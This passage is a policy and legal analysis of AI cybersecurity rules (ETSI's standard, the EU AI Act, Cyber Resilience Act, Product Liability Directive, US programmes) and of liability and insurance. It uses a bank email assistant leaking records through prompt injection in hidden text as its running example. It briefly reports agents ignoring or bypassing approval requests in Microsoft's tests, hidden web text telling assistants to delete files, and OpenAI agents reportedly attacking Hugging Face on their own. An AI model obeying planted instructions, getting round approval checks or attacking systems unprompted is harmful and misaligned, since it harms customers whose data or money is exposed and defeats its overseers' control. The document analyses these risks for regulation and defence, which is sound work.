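The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025 and took it to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a global standard. This led to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies have to follow it only if a law or contract requires them to.

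Both documents contain 13 principles, grouped into five phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle has more specific provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who wants to comply and "should" marks a recommendation. Neither document is meant for academics who build systems only for research and will never deploy them.

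ETSI assigns the work to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy or maintain one, and data custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity. Twelve of its 13 principles are labelled with the roles they mainly apply to.

| Mainly applies to | Principles | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Developers alone | 1 | Documenting data, models and prompts |
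| Developers and operators | 8 | Secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility, infrastructure, testing, updates, monitoring, disposal |
| Developers, operators and data custodians | 3 | Staff awareness, tracking and protecting assets, supply chain |
| No label | 1 | Communication with end users and other people affected, mostly a job for operators |

Developers therefore appear in 12 labels and operators in 11. When a label names two parties, each could wait for the other to act, but many of the provisions are more precise than their labels. For example, operators "shall conduct testing prior to the system being deployed with support from Developers", and developers "shall provide security updates and patches, where possible". Both must publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws, although more than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined had no public channel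 for such reports.

ETSI's choice between "shall" (a requirement) and "should" (a recommendation) matters as much as the labels. ETSI requires developers to test a model before release but only recommends that they share the findings with operators. It requires operators to log what the system and its users do but only recommends that they analyse the logs. A bank operating a model could therefore comply in full even if nobody reads the log that shows an attack in progress.

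The UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) explains some of these choices. The government consulted on a draft and received 123 responses. It recommended, rather than required, that developers give operators their documentation, because some developers might find this complicated. It also cut back detailed provisions on testing systems with attacks, partly because there was no agreed international framework for such testing.

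### The bank under the standard

The bank built its email assistant and runs it, so it is both a developer and an operator. It also controls access to its customers' records, which makes it a data custodian. The vendor of the language model is a second developer. The connector's maker is harder to classify, because a connector is neither a model nor a complete AI system. Respondents to the UK consultation noticed this kind of gap. Of the 109 who answered a question about the roles, 62% supported the government's scheme and 29% opposed it, and the most common comment from both groups was that it needed more roles.

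| Provision | Who would carry it out | Status | Effect in the bank example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of outside components | Bank | Required | Could reveal that the connector can open every customer's record |
| Limit the system's permissions to what it needs | Bank | Required | Would stop the leak |
| Tell operators about threats that developers cannot resolve | Model vendor | Required | Would warn the bank about prompt injection |
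| Test before deployment | Bank, with the vendor's support | Required | Might find the attack with hidden text |
| Use independent testers | Bank and vendor | Recommended | Would make the test harder to pass |
| Build in human oversight | Bank and vendor | Recommended | Might stop the outgoing email |
| Help people affected by an incident | Bank and vendor | Recommended | Might limit the fraud that follows |

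The rule on permissions is the most valuable one here, and ETSI made it a requirement. But the duty falls on the bank, while the connector's maker decides what permissions exist. ETSI allows an operator to use a poorly documented or poorly secured component only if it justifies the decision in writing, adds its own controls and shares the documentation with end users.

The rule on human oversight is stricter than it appears in the table. If the bank relies on staff approval to reduce the risk, it must verify that the approval step works. This is sensible, because Microsoft's testers got agents to ignore or bypass requests for approval.

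The ETSI standard offers little to the customers whose details leaked. It calls such people "affected entities" and only recommends that developers and operators support them after an incident. It adds that the parties should agree on the process in contracts with end users, but these customers may never have used the assistant. Liability law, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive, governs compensation.

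### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main rule on attacks covers only systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their defences must address poisoning of the training data or of ready-made components, evasion, and attacks on confidential information. Prompt injection is not on the list, but it is clearly an attempt to alter a system's outputs.

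Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act uses "robustness" for resistance to errors and faults, and puts deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity". Machine-learning researchers usually call resistance to attack "robustness", so an engineer and a lawyer could easily misunderstand each other. The article requires an "appropriate" level of each but gives no figure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article and in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models.

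Several systems that attackers have good reason to target do not count as high-risk under the Act. Its list of biometric uses excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, as ID.me's face recognition did in the wig fraud. Its entry on credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud. It also doesn't list assistants that answer questions about card fees. The list reflects how much a system could harm people's health, safety or rights, which is a reasonable basis for regulating AI in general but doesn't reliably show which systems criminals will attack.

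### Duties along the supply chain

If a bank buys a ready-made assistant and uses it to judge loan applications, the system becomes high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the bank then becomes the system's "provider", the AI Act's term for the party with the main duties, and the original vendor stops being its provider. The vendor must still help the bank, and since July 2026 the Act has specified that this includes providing technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and technical access for testing.

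This would give the bank much of what operators usually lack. But the vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many vendors will presumably add this to their terms.

A bank that builds its own high-risk system is the provider from the start. It must have a written agreement with each supplier of its model, tools or other components, setting out the information, access and help it needs to comply. The Commission's AI Office may publish template terms for these agreements, which would help banks that lack bargaining power. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, so the maker of an open-source connector would have no duty to the bank under this rule.

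*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often much more complex and changeable than the roles set out in the Act. Making the last company in the chain responsible for the whole system is also risky. Laufer and colleagues showed that a developer may do less if the law obliges the firm that adapts its model to make up the difference.

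The Act reduces this danger by also giving duties to the developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes such a model takes on these duties only in exceptional cases. If a bank trained a model further on its own letters, the duties would therefore probably stay with the original developer.

The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires their developers to test them with attacks, report serious incidents and secure both the model and the equipment it runs on. The testing is for systemic risks, so a prompt injection that works against one bank is unlikely to count, but one that could hijack every agent built on a popular model might. Securing the equipment mainly protects the model from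 theft or tampering.

Supervision is divided in a similar way. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the AI Office alone supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. According to the law firm Cooley, national authorities keep their role in supervising financial institutions. If attackers fooled the bank's assistant, the Commission could examine the model while a national authority examined the bank. The two would need to share their findings to work out what went wrong.

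### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. The bank's connector could count as such a product if the bank installs it as software. A model the bank reaches only over the internet is generally a service, which the Act doesn't cover unless it is part of such a product.

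Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer has the main duties. It must assess the product's security risks and take them into account from planning through to maintenance (Springlex, *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers*, 2024). If the product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting the Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act (Springlex, *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*, 2024). But the essential requirements cover all kinds of software, so protection against poisoning or evasion will depend on whether the manufacturer considers these attacks when it assesses the risks.

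Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have also had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, for an exploited flaw, a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

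ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* counts a flaw as exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration is not enough. Even if an attacker used hidden text to make the connector release records, its maker might still argue that the connector had worked as designed and had no flaw to report. Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain took that position in the dispute over the Model Context Protocol.

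ENISA counts a measure as a fix even if it only reduces the problem. For prompt injection, an update offering narrower permissions could therefore start the 14-day period even though an attacker could still fool the model.

These reports could supply some of the missing evidence on how often real attacks succeed. ENISA must prepare a report on trends every two years, with the first due by September 2028. The reporting system will later also accept voluntary reports of threats and near misses. For attacks on agents, the reports of near misses may be more informative, because recorded attempts greatly outnumber known losses.

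### What applies when

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its preamble, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates. The later dates for the Cyber Resilience Act come from Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) and ENISA.

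| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act reporting by manufacturers |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 11 December 2027 | Most remaining Cyber Resilience Act duties, including reporting by organisations that support open-source products |
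| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. This could discourage improvements, because a vendor that rebuilt an old system to contain attacks might bring it under the Act. Existing systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they are not substantially modified.

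The amendments also weakened a duty that applies whatever the level of risk. Companies that supply or deploy AI used to have to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. A short course could satisfy this duty even if it didn't teach the staff who use the email assistant about prompt injection.

### Voluntary programmes in the United States

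In the United States, federal guidance on defending AI is mostly voluntary. NIST's published vocabulary describes the attacks and what might reduce them. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to document who is responsible for managing risk, but lets them choose who that is. ETSI cites both documents in its standard, so some of NIST's work has reached companies in Europe as requirements.

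Much of the American effort goes into sharing information. In January 2025 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, released a playbook of voluntary procedures for telling the government and other companies about threats to AI systems (CISA, 2025). In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where companies would exchange warnings. In February 2026 a senior CISA official described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

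IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre for sharing threat information, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use existing centres rather than create a specialised one for AI. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its members already know and trust one another, and a new centre would take years to build that trust. However, a specialised centre could hire people who understand attacks on models, and it would see attacks from every industry. Either arrangement would cost little compared with the tests and redesigns that regulation can require.

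Legal protection is important because a company that reports an attack risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while others get most of the benefit. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new federal council for discussing threats lacks the liability protections that companies valued most in its predecessor. In November 2026, a 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyber threats was also close to expiring.

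On 12 November a federal task force on AI discussed standards for developers and ways to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. The discussion was about attacks that criminals carry out with AI. A reporting scheme designed for those might not cover attacks on AI systems that are made without AI, such as an email written by a person that fools a bank's assistant.

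Federal agencies have also addressed model developers directly. In October CISA and the National Security Agency recommended stronger sandboxes and independent testing for the most advanced systems. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes this as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments where developers test models. This guidance too is voluntary. Its main purpose is to stop models from escaping, though a good sandbox would also contain an agent that an attacker had hijacked.

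Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory. Johnson (2026) reported this in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, two days before the agencies' guidance appeared. Another proposal, from August, would designate AI as critical infrastructure and make CISA the lead agency. The designation would give the industry access to federal services and tools, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. It would mainly help companies that build models and data centres, and taxpayers would pay much of the cost.

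The White House's AI task force did not include CISA. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts worry the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without the agency. The government has therefore not settled which of its agencies should lead the work.

### Checks by use, procurement and public testing

In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Marcus Comiter proposed that before using AI for a task, an organisation should consider how easily someone could attack the system, how much damage an attack would do and whether the task could be done without AI. Regulators would make these checks compulsory for important uses in their own industries, much as the payment card industry imposes security rules on shops.

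This would mostly change what operators do, since they choose the use. The check is cheap, but it could lead a bank to give up a profitable use of AI. The closest thing to a large-scale trial is the AI Act's high-risk rules, which do not yet apply. ETSI requires organisations to make a similar assessment before deciding to create an AI system, but without the threat of a penalty. Comiter's question about alternatives is particularly useful for agents. A bank that asked it might find that an ordinary web form answers most questions about card fees and gives an attacker no model to fool.

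Governments can also use their buying power. A few respondents to the UK consultation wanted the government to promote its code through procurement, and the government replied that it was working with the officials responsible. Requiring vendors to follow such a code puts the work on those that want public contracts. Other customers also benefit if the vendor improves the product for everyone, for example by narrowing a popular connector's permissions because a ministry insisted on it. However, the government pays higher prices and gets fewer bids from small vendors that cannot afford the paperwork. The American Orange Book scheme worked this way for ordinary software, with government staff doing the evaluation. Officials buying AI today would need similar expertise or have to accept whatever test results the vendor chose to show them.

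Some respondents preferred a certification scheme, in which an outside body would confirm that a company follows the code. ETSI has since published a method for assessing compliance with its standard, so a scheme is feasible. Certification would help small customers most, since they cannot inspect a vendor themselves. But if vendors choose and pay their assessors, they will have a reason to look for lenient ones, as they did under the Common Criteria.

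Public testing teams avoid that problem because taxpayers pay them. The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to evaluate advanced models, including before release. The institute has tested how well the models' safeguards hold up, but the developer has to provide access and respond to the findings. It has focused mainly on catastrophic misuse, so a bank cannot learn from its tests whether a particular assistant will leak records. A public team could also test common combinations of models and connectors. Thousands of small operators use these, and none has enough at stake to pay for a thorough test alone.

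### Defence on paper

Many of ETSI's provisions require a document, such as an inventory, a policy or a recovery plan, and a company could produce all of these documents without making any attack harder.

ETSI requires developers to record where they obtained public training data, and recommends keeping each page's address and the time of collection. If someone later discovers that an attacker poisoned a website, the developer can check whether it copied the site before or after the attack. Without the record, the developer might have to retrain the model or accept the risk.

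Regulators could instead require a result, such as that no more than 1% of attacks succeed. But the success rate depends on the attacker, as Anthropic's coding tests with two automated attackers showed, and a vendor would have an incentive to test with the weaker one.

A rule about design is harder to evade. An inspector can read a connector's code and confirm that it refuses requests for other customers' records, whatever the model outputs, without having to find a skilled attacker to test it. ETSI's requirement on permissions is close to such a rule, and it would be stronger if it specified that the limit must work outside the model.

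### Requirements that nobody can yet meet

ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". The Cyber Resilience Act requires that products be sold without known exploitable vulnerabilities. David C says that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. If it isn't, no language model can meet a literal reading of either requirement.

A strict regulator could therefore ban almost every agent, while a lenient one might accept any effort. ETSI leaves room for a middle position, acknowledging that AI systems will remain riskier than other software even with controls in place. It requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve. Operators must pass this information on to end users, though it is useful only to people who can act on it.

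These requirements make more sense for the whole system than for the model alone. Limits on which records the bank's assistant can open and where it can send replies still work when the model follows instructions in hidden text, and engineers can already build them. A standard could require these limits now for assistants that handle private records, and leave developers to test, report and improve the model's own resistance.

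The AI Act has contained its general rule on attacks since 2024, but the EU delayed applying it because companies could not be sure how to demonstrate compliance without technical standards. The delay was fair to companies, but it left customers without the rule's protection for another 16 months.

### Small operators

The UK government asked organisations whether its code would have financial or other effects on them. Of the 65 that answered, 62% expected some, but very few gave figures. Respondents also worried about finding people with the right skills. The government replied, also without giving figures, that good security costs less than a successful attack. That may be true on average but false for a small firm whose agent only drafts advertisements.

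The EU allows smaller companies simpler documentation and lower caps on fines, and in 2026 it extended this relief to many companies with up to 749 employees. These measures make compliance cheaper, but a small company's AI agent can have as much access to money and private records, relative to the size of the business, as a large company's.

ETSI's labels assign duties to operators under 11 of the 13 principles, and ETSI counts any business that deploys an AI system as an operator. If 2,000 plumbing firms using the same assistant each spent two days assessing its risks, that would take 4,000 working days, mostly spent repeating the same assessment. Few of the firms would know enough to do it well. The vendor could do it once, with better information, and publish the result.

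The firm would still have to make some decisions, because the vendor does not know which invoices the agent should pay. But the vendor could turn payments off by default and require any owner who turns them on to set a spending limit and list approved suppliers. Most owners could do that without reading a standard.

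## Liability and insurance for failed defence

Even with safe default settings, an attacker will sometimes get money or records out of an agent, and liability law decides who bears the loss. It compensates victims, and it can also give companies more reason to prevent attacks by making them pay when attacks succeed. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the bank ignored €3 million of losses that would fall on its customers. If the law made it cover those losses, the bank would count the full €4 million when deciding how much to spend on security.

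### The cheapest preventer

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. A loss should therefore fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party will compare the cost of prevention with the losses it would otherwise pay for and choose whichever is cheaper.

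Suppose 10,000 operators use the same agent. A flaw in it will cost each operator's customers an expected €3,000 over the product's life, or €30 million in total. The vendor can remove the flaw for €2 million. Each operator could instead block attacks with its own filter for €5,000, or €50 million in total.

If operators must compensate their customers, none will buy a €5,000 filter to avoid an expected loss of €3,000. They would gain by each paying the vendor €200 towards a €2 million fix, but somebody would have to organise 10,000 contributions. If the vendor must compensate the customers, it will spend the €2 million to avoid paying €30 million. The principle does not require a fix that costs more than the losses it prevents. With only 500 operators, the expected losses would be €1.5 million, and paying them would be cheaper than removing the flaw.

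Now suppose the flaw is a weakness to prompt injection that the vendor cannot remove. Each operator can restrict the agent's access to records for €1,000, which cuts its expected loss from €3,000 to €500. If the vendor pays for all losses, operators have little reason to restrict access, and the vendor will recover the €30 million through higher prices. Operators should bear the losses in this case, because each will then restrict access and the total cost will fall to €15 million.

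In a third version, an operator can restrict access only if the vendor builds a setting for it. Building the setting costs €2 million, and each operator then spends €300 adjusting it to its business. Because both have to act, the best rule makes the vendor liable if the setting is missing or fails, and the operator liable if it left a working setting unused.

| Who can prevent the loss | Total cost if operators are liable | Total cost if the vendor is liable | Total cost if each is liable for its own omission |
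|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor cheaply, operators expensively | €30 million | €2 million | €2 million |
| Operators only | €15 million | €30 million | €15 million |
| Both, acting together | €30 million | €30 million | €10 million |

The last column looks best in every row, but it requires a court to work out what each party should have done. The table also assumes that the parties cannot solve the problem by contract. A vendor liable for everything could require customers to use the setting, but would then have to check that they did.

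Courts rarely have figures for the cost of a harm and the cost of preventing it. Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested in 1972 that a court need only ask which party was better placed to compare the two costs and act on the comparison. That party is the vendor for the model's own resistance to attack, and usually the operator for access to records, unless the operator is a small firm relying on the vendor's default settings.

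### What the EU's Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products, meaning they must pay even if nobody proves that they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that first reach the market or go into use on or after 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new. The EU corrected it in May 2026.

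Lawyers used to disagree about whether software counted as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. It therefore covers hosted models, which the Cyber Resilience Act generally does not.

An agent launched in October 2026 stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. An update or an AI system's continued learning can do this. For example, if a vendor gave an old email assistant the power to delete files, the new directive might apply from that point.

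The bank that built its own email assistant would count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Merely using someone else's product does not make a person a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small businesses in Austria, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT.

The model developer and the connector's maker could also be liable, as manufacturers of components. A victim can claim full damages from any liable party, which can then try to recover a share from the others. A component's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the whole product. The model developer would surely use this defence, pointing out that the bank had let the assistant open every customer's record.

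The rules for add-ons matter for agents that accept connectors from many companies. A vendor is responsible for a connector's defects if it presents the connector as part of its product, even if another company supplies the connector, but not if it only makes it technically possible to attach the connector.

### Who can claim, and for which losses

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property that the owner uses only for work and any data used for work. In the preamble, the European Union adds that data leaks are different from the destruction of data, and that privacy violations and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves.

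| What the attack does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Leaks customers' account details | No |
| Lets a fraudster use those details to take a customer's savings | Probably not, since the loss is purely financial |
| Leaves a customer with a medically recognised psychological illness | Possibly, for therapy and lost income |
| Forces the bank to investigate and write to its customers | No, because the bank is not a natural person |
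| Makes an agent on a home computer delete family photos | Yes, if the agent was defective and recovering the photos costs money |
| Makes the same agent delete a plumber's invoices | No, because the data is for work |

The directive therefore provides almost no remedy for the main harm in the bank example. It fits the attack that Google found on the public web, in which hidden text contained instructions for AI assistants to delete all the files on a user's machine. The bank can use the directive only to seek a contribution from another liable manufacturer after compensating an injured customer.

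Customers whose details leaked would have to rely on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which the directive leaves unchanged. They can claim compensation from the bank, which controlled the data, for financial and non-financial harm. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that data theft by outsiders does not in itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its security was appropriate. This gives the bank a good reason to restrict the assistant's access. The connector's maker is under less pressure, unless the bank can recover money from it under their contract.

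In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have filled part of this gap. It would have made it easier to prove claims under national fault-based liability laws, which can cover losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act's fines do not compensate anyone, and the Act would not treat the bank's email assistant as high-risk.

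### Defects, updates and attackers

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A cybersecurity weakness can be a defect, and a product is presumed defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement, such as a relevant one under the AI Act. The existence of a better product does not prove that an older one was defective, so a claimant cannot rely only on a test showing that the latest model resists attacks better.

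Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so a vendor could not escape liability just by documenting that the agent may follow hidden instructions. This weakens the legal advantage that vendors gain over business customers when they disclose a flaw instead of fixing it.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product's launch. They lose this defence if they could have supplied a security update needed to keep the product safe but did not. The directive makes the manufacturer liable if the lack of an update causes harm that the directive covers, though it does not itself require anyone to issue updates. If the owner failed to install an update, the manufacturer may owe less or nothing. The vendor of a hosted agent can rarely blame the customer for this, because the vendor installs the updates itself.

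For prompt injection, the missing update might be a limit on what the agent can do. Suppose a vendor learns that web pages can make its agent delete files. The vendor could add a confirmation step that the model cannot bypass, but it leaves the agent unchanged for a year. A victim can then argue that the product lacked a necessary update, even though nobody knows how to make the model itself fully resistant.

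The attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The preamble to the European Union's law gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer also cannot limit this liability by contract, so a software company's usual liability cap has no effect on these claims. The companies in the supply chain can still divide the cost among themselves. A company that uses a small software maker's component can agree not to recover the money from that maker, which could protect the maker of a connector. According to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026), the German and Slovak drafts left out the provision allowing such agreements. The German government considered it unnecessary because existing contract law already allowed them.

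### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, and all 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

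Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October, and it was published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had only a ministry draft in early December. Bulgaria's government had not sent its bill to parliament by 27 November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*. The bill would apply retroactively to products launched after 8 December.

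A victim generally cannot use the directive itself to sue a private company in a country that has missed the deadline for putting it into national law. Existing rules apply until the country passes that law, and the victim may still have to argue over whether software is a product. Vendors that sell across Europe have to prepare for the new rules anyway, so the delay may affect victims' claims more than it affects product design.

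### Negligence and consumer protection in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Victims mostly rely on state law, especially negligence, for which they must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care that resembles Calabresi's reasoning. A party is careless if

B < P × L

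where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. In the second version of the worked case, an operator could avoid €2,500 of expected loss by spending €1,000, so under Hand's formula it would be negligent not to.

American courts can hold a negligent company liable for harm caused by a criminal if the crime was the danger the company should have guarded against. A bank that uses an assistant to read strangers' messages, for example, would struggle to argue that a malicious email was unforeseeable.

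The type of loss is often a bigger obstacle. In many states, people cannot recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim unless they had a contract or some special relationship with the defendant. A bank's customer has a relationship with the bank but usually none with the company that made the connector. The bank's contract with that company probably limits what the bank can recover. The connector's maker may therefore pay little even if it could have prevented the loss most cheaply.

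Consumer protection law fills some of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, such as advertising an agent as secure when the vendor knows it is not, and against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. In a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that unfair practices can include poor cybersecurity. The unfairness test suits people who run an agent at home, since they cannot see or repair its weaknesses. But the FTC can pursue only a few cases, and its orders often change a company's conduct without repaying the victims.

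Members of Congress have proposed moving liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish information about how the systems work. For prompt injection, the RISE Act could place the loss on someone who cannot prevent it, because a doctor cannot catch a hidden instruction in a medical record that only the model reads. The protection makes sense for errors the professional can catch.

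### Who answers for an agent

Bruce Schneier, an American security specialist, argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it, much as it treats an employee. He cites two cases from outside the United States. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a discount its chatbot had promised, rejecting the airline's claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, although Google argued that users could check them. Since January 2026 a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

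Both of Schneier's cases concerned ordinary errors, in which no outsider had manipulated the chatbot or the summaries. The principle gives a less certain answer when someone has. A bank may have to honour what its clerk tells a customer, but if a skilled fraudster tricks the clerk into revealing records, a court may also ask whether the bank's training and procedures were adequate. For a hijacked agent, the similar question would be whether the bank had limited what the agent could reveal. Treating the agent like an employee is also little help in deciding the vendor's share of liability, because employees have no equivalent of a vendor that could have made them harder to fool.

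The law is also unsettled for agents that attack others without being prompted by an outsider. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that in September OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question.

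A ruling against OpenAI would not settle who pays when a criminal hijacks a bank's assistant. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so no separate operator could share the blame. In the bank's case, the model developer, the connector's maker and the bank could each have prevented the leak, and a criminal caused it deliberately.

### What insurance covers

Insurers could reward firms for defending their systems before an attack happens. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of losing €1 million to an attack on its agent. Its insurer would pay €10,000 a year on average. If narrower permissions halve the chance, the insurer can cut the premium by up to €5,000. A control that costs €3,000 a year can then pay for itself, even if the firm's managers know nothing about prompt injection. An insurer can also make a control a condition of cover. After heavy losses to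 ransomware around 2020, many insurers required companies to use a second login step besides a password.

Few older policies mention AI, so cover depends on the kind of loss. A cyber policy typically pays to investigate a data leak and notify the people affected. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance covers a vendor when customers claim that its product failed, and general liability insurance covers injuries and damage to property. If an AI agent is authorised to make a payment but makes it on a criminal's instructions, cyber and crime policies can both leave the loss uncovered.

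Insurance wording has begun to address AI explicitly, sometimes to exclude it and sometimes to cover it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The cyber insurer Coalition had already added wording in 2024 that expressly covers security failures caused by AI. An operator may therefore be covered for a data leak under one policy but not for physical damage under another. Operators should ask their insurers in writing whether prompt injection is covered before connecting an agent to anything valuable.

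The new European rules create further gaps in insurance cover. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their product liability, cyber and technology policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury. In Germany, the press release *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns insurance brokers that businesses face new liabilities and gaps in cover, and urges brokers to review existing policies.

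### Why premiums are hard to set

An insurer must know how much a control reduces losses to offer a fair discount for it. Suppose narrower permissions cut the yearly chance of a loss from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence, the insurer would need to follow about 4,700 firms with the control and 4,700 without it for a year. Very few losses from attacks on machine learning are public, and many firms could not prove that an agent caused an incident. Most of the firms in the study would probably be using different models by the end of that year.

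Without such data, an insurer may charge all customers about the same or rely on a questionnaire. A firm can truthfully answer that a person approves its agent's payments even if that person approves everything. The insurer would learn more by testing the customer's actual system, but the tests may cost more than a small firm's premium.

Many insured firms can also suffer losses at the same time. If 10,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance a year of losing €1 million, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or €100 million, and the total will seldom be far from that. If all the firms use the same model and there is a 1% chance a year that one attack hits them all, the average is still €100 million a year, but the insurer owes €10 billion in a year when the attack happens. The insurer may respond by setting low limits or excluding these losses. If it excludes them, the customer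 gets no discount for good defence.

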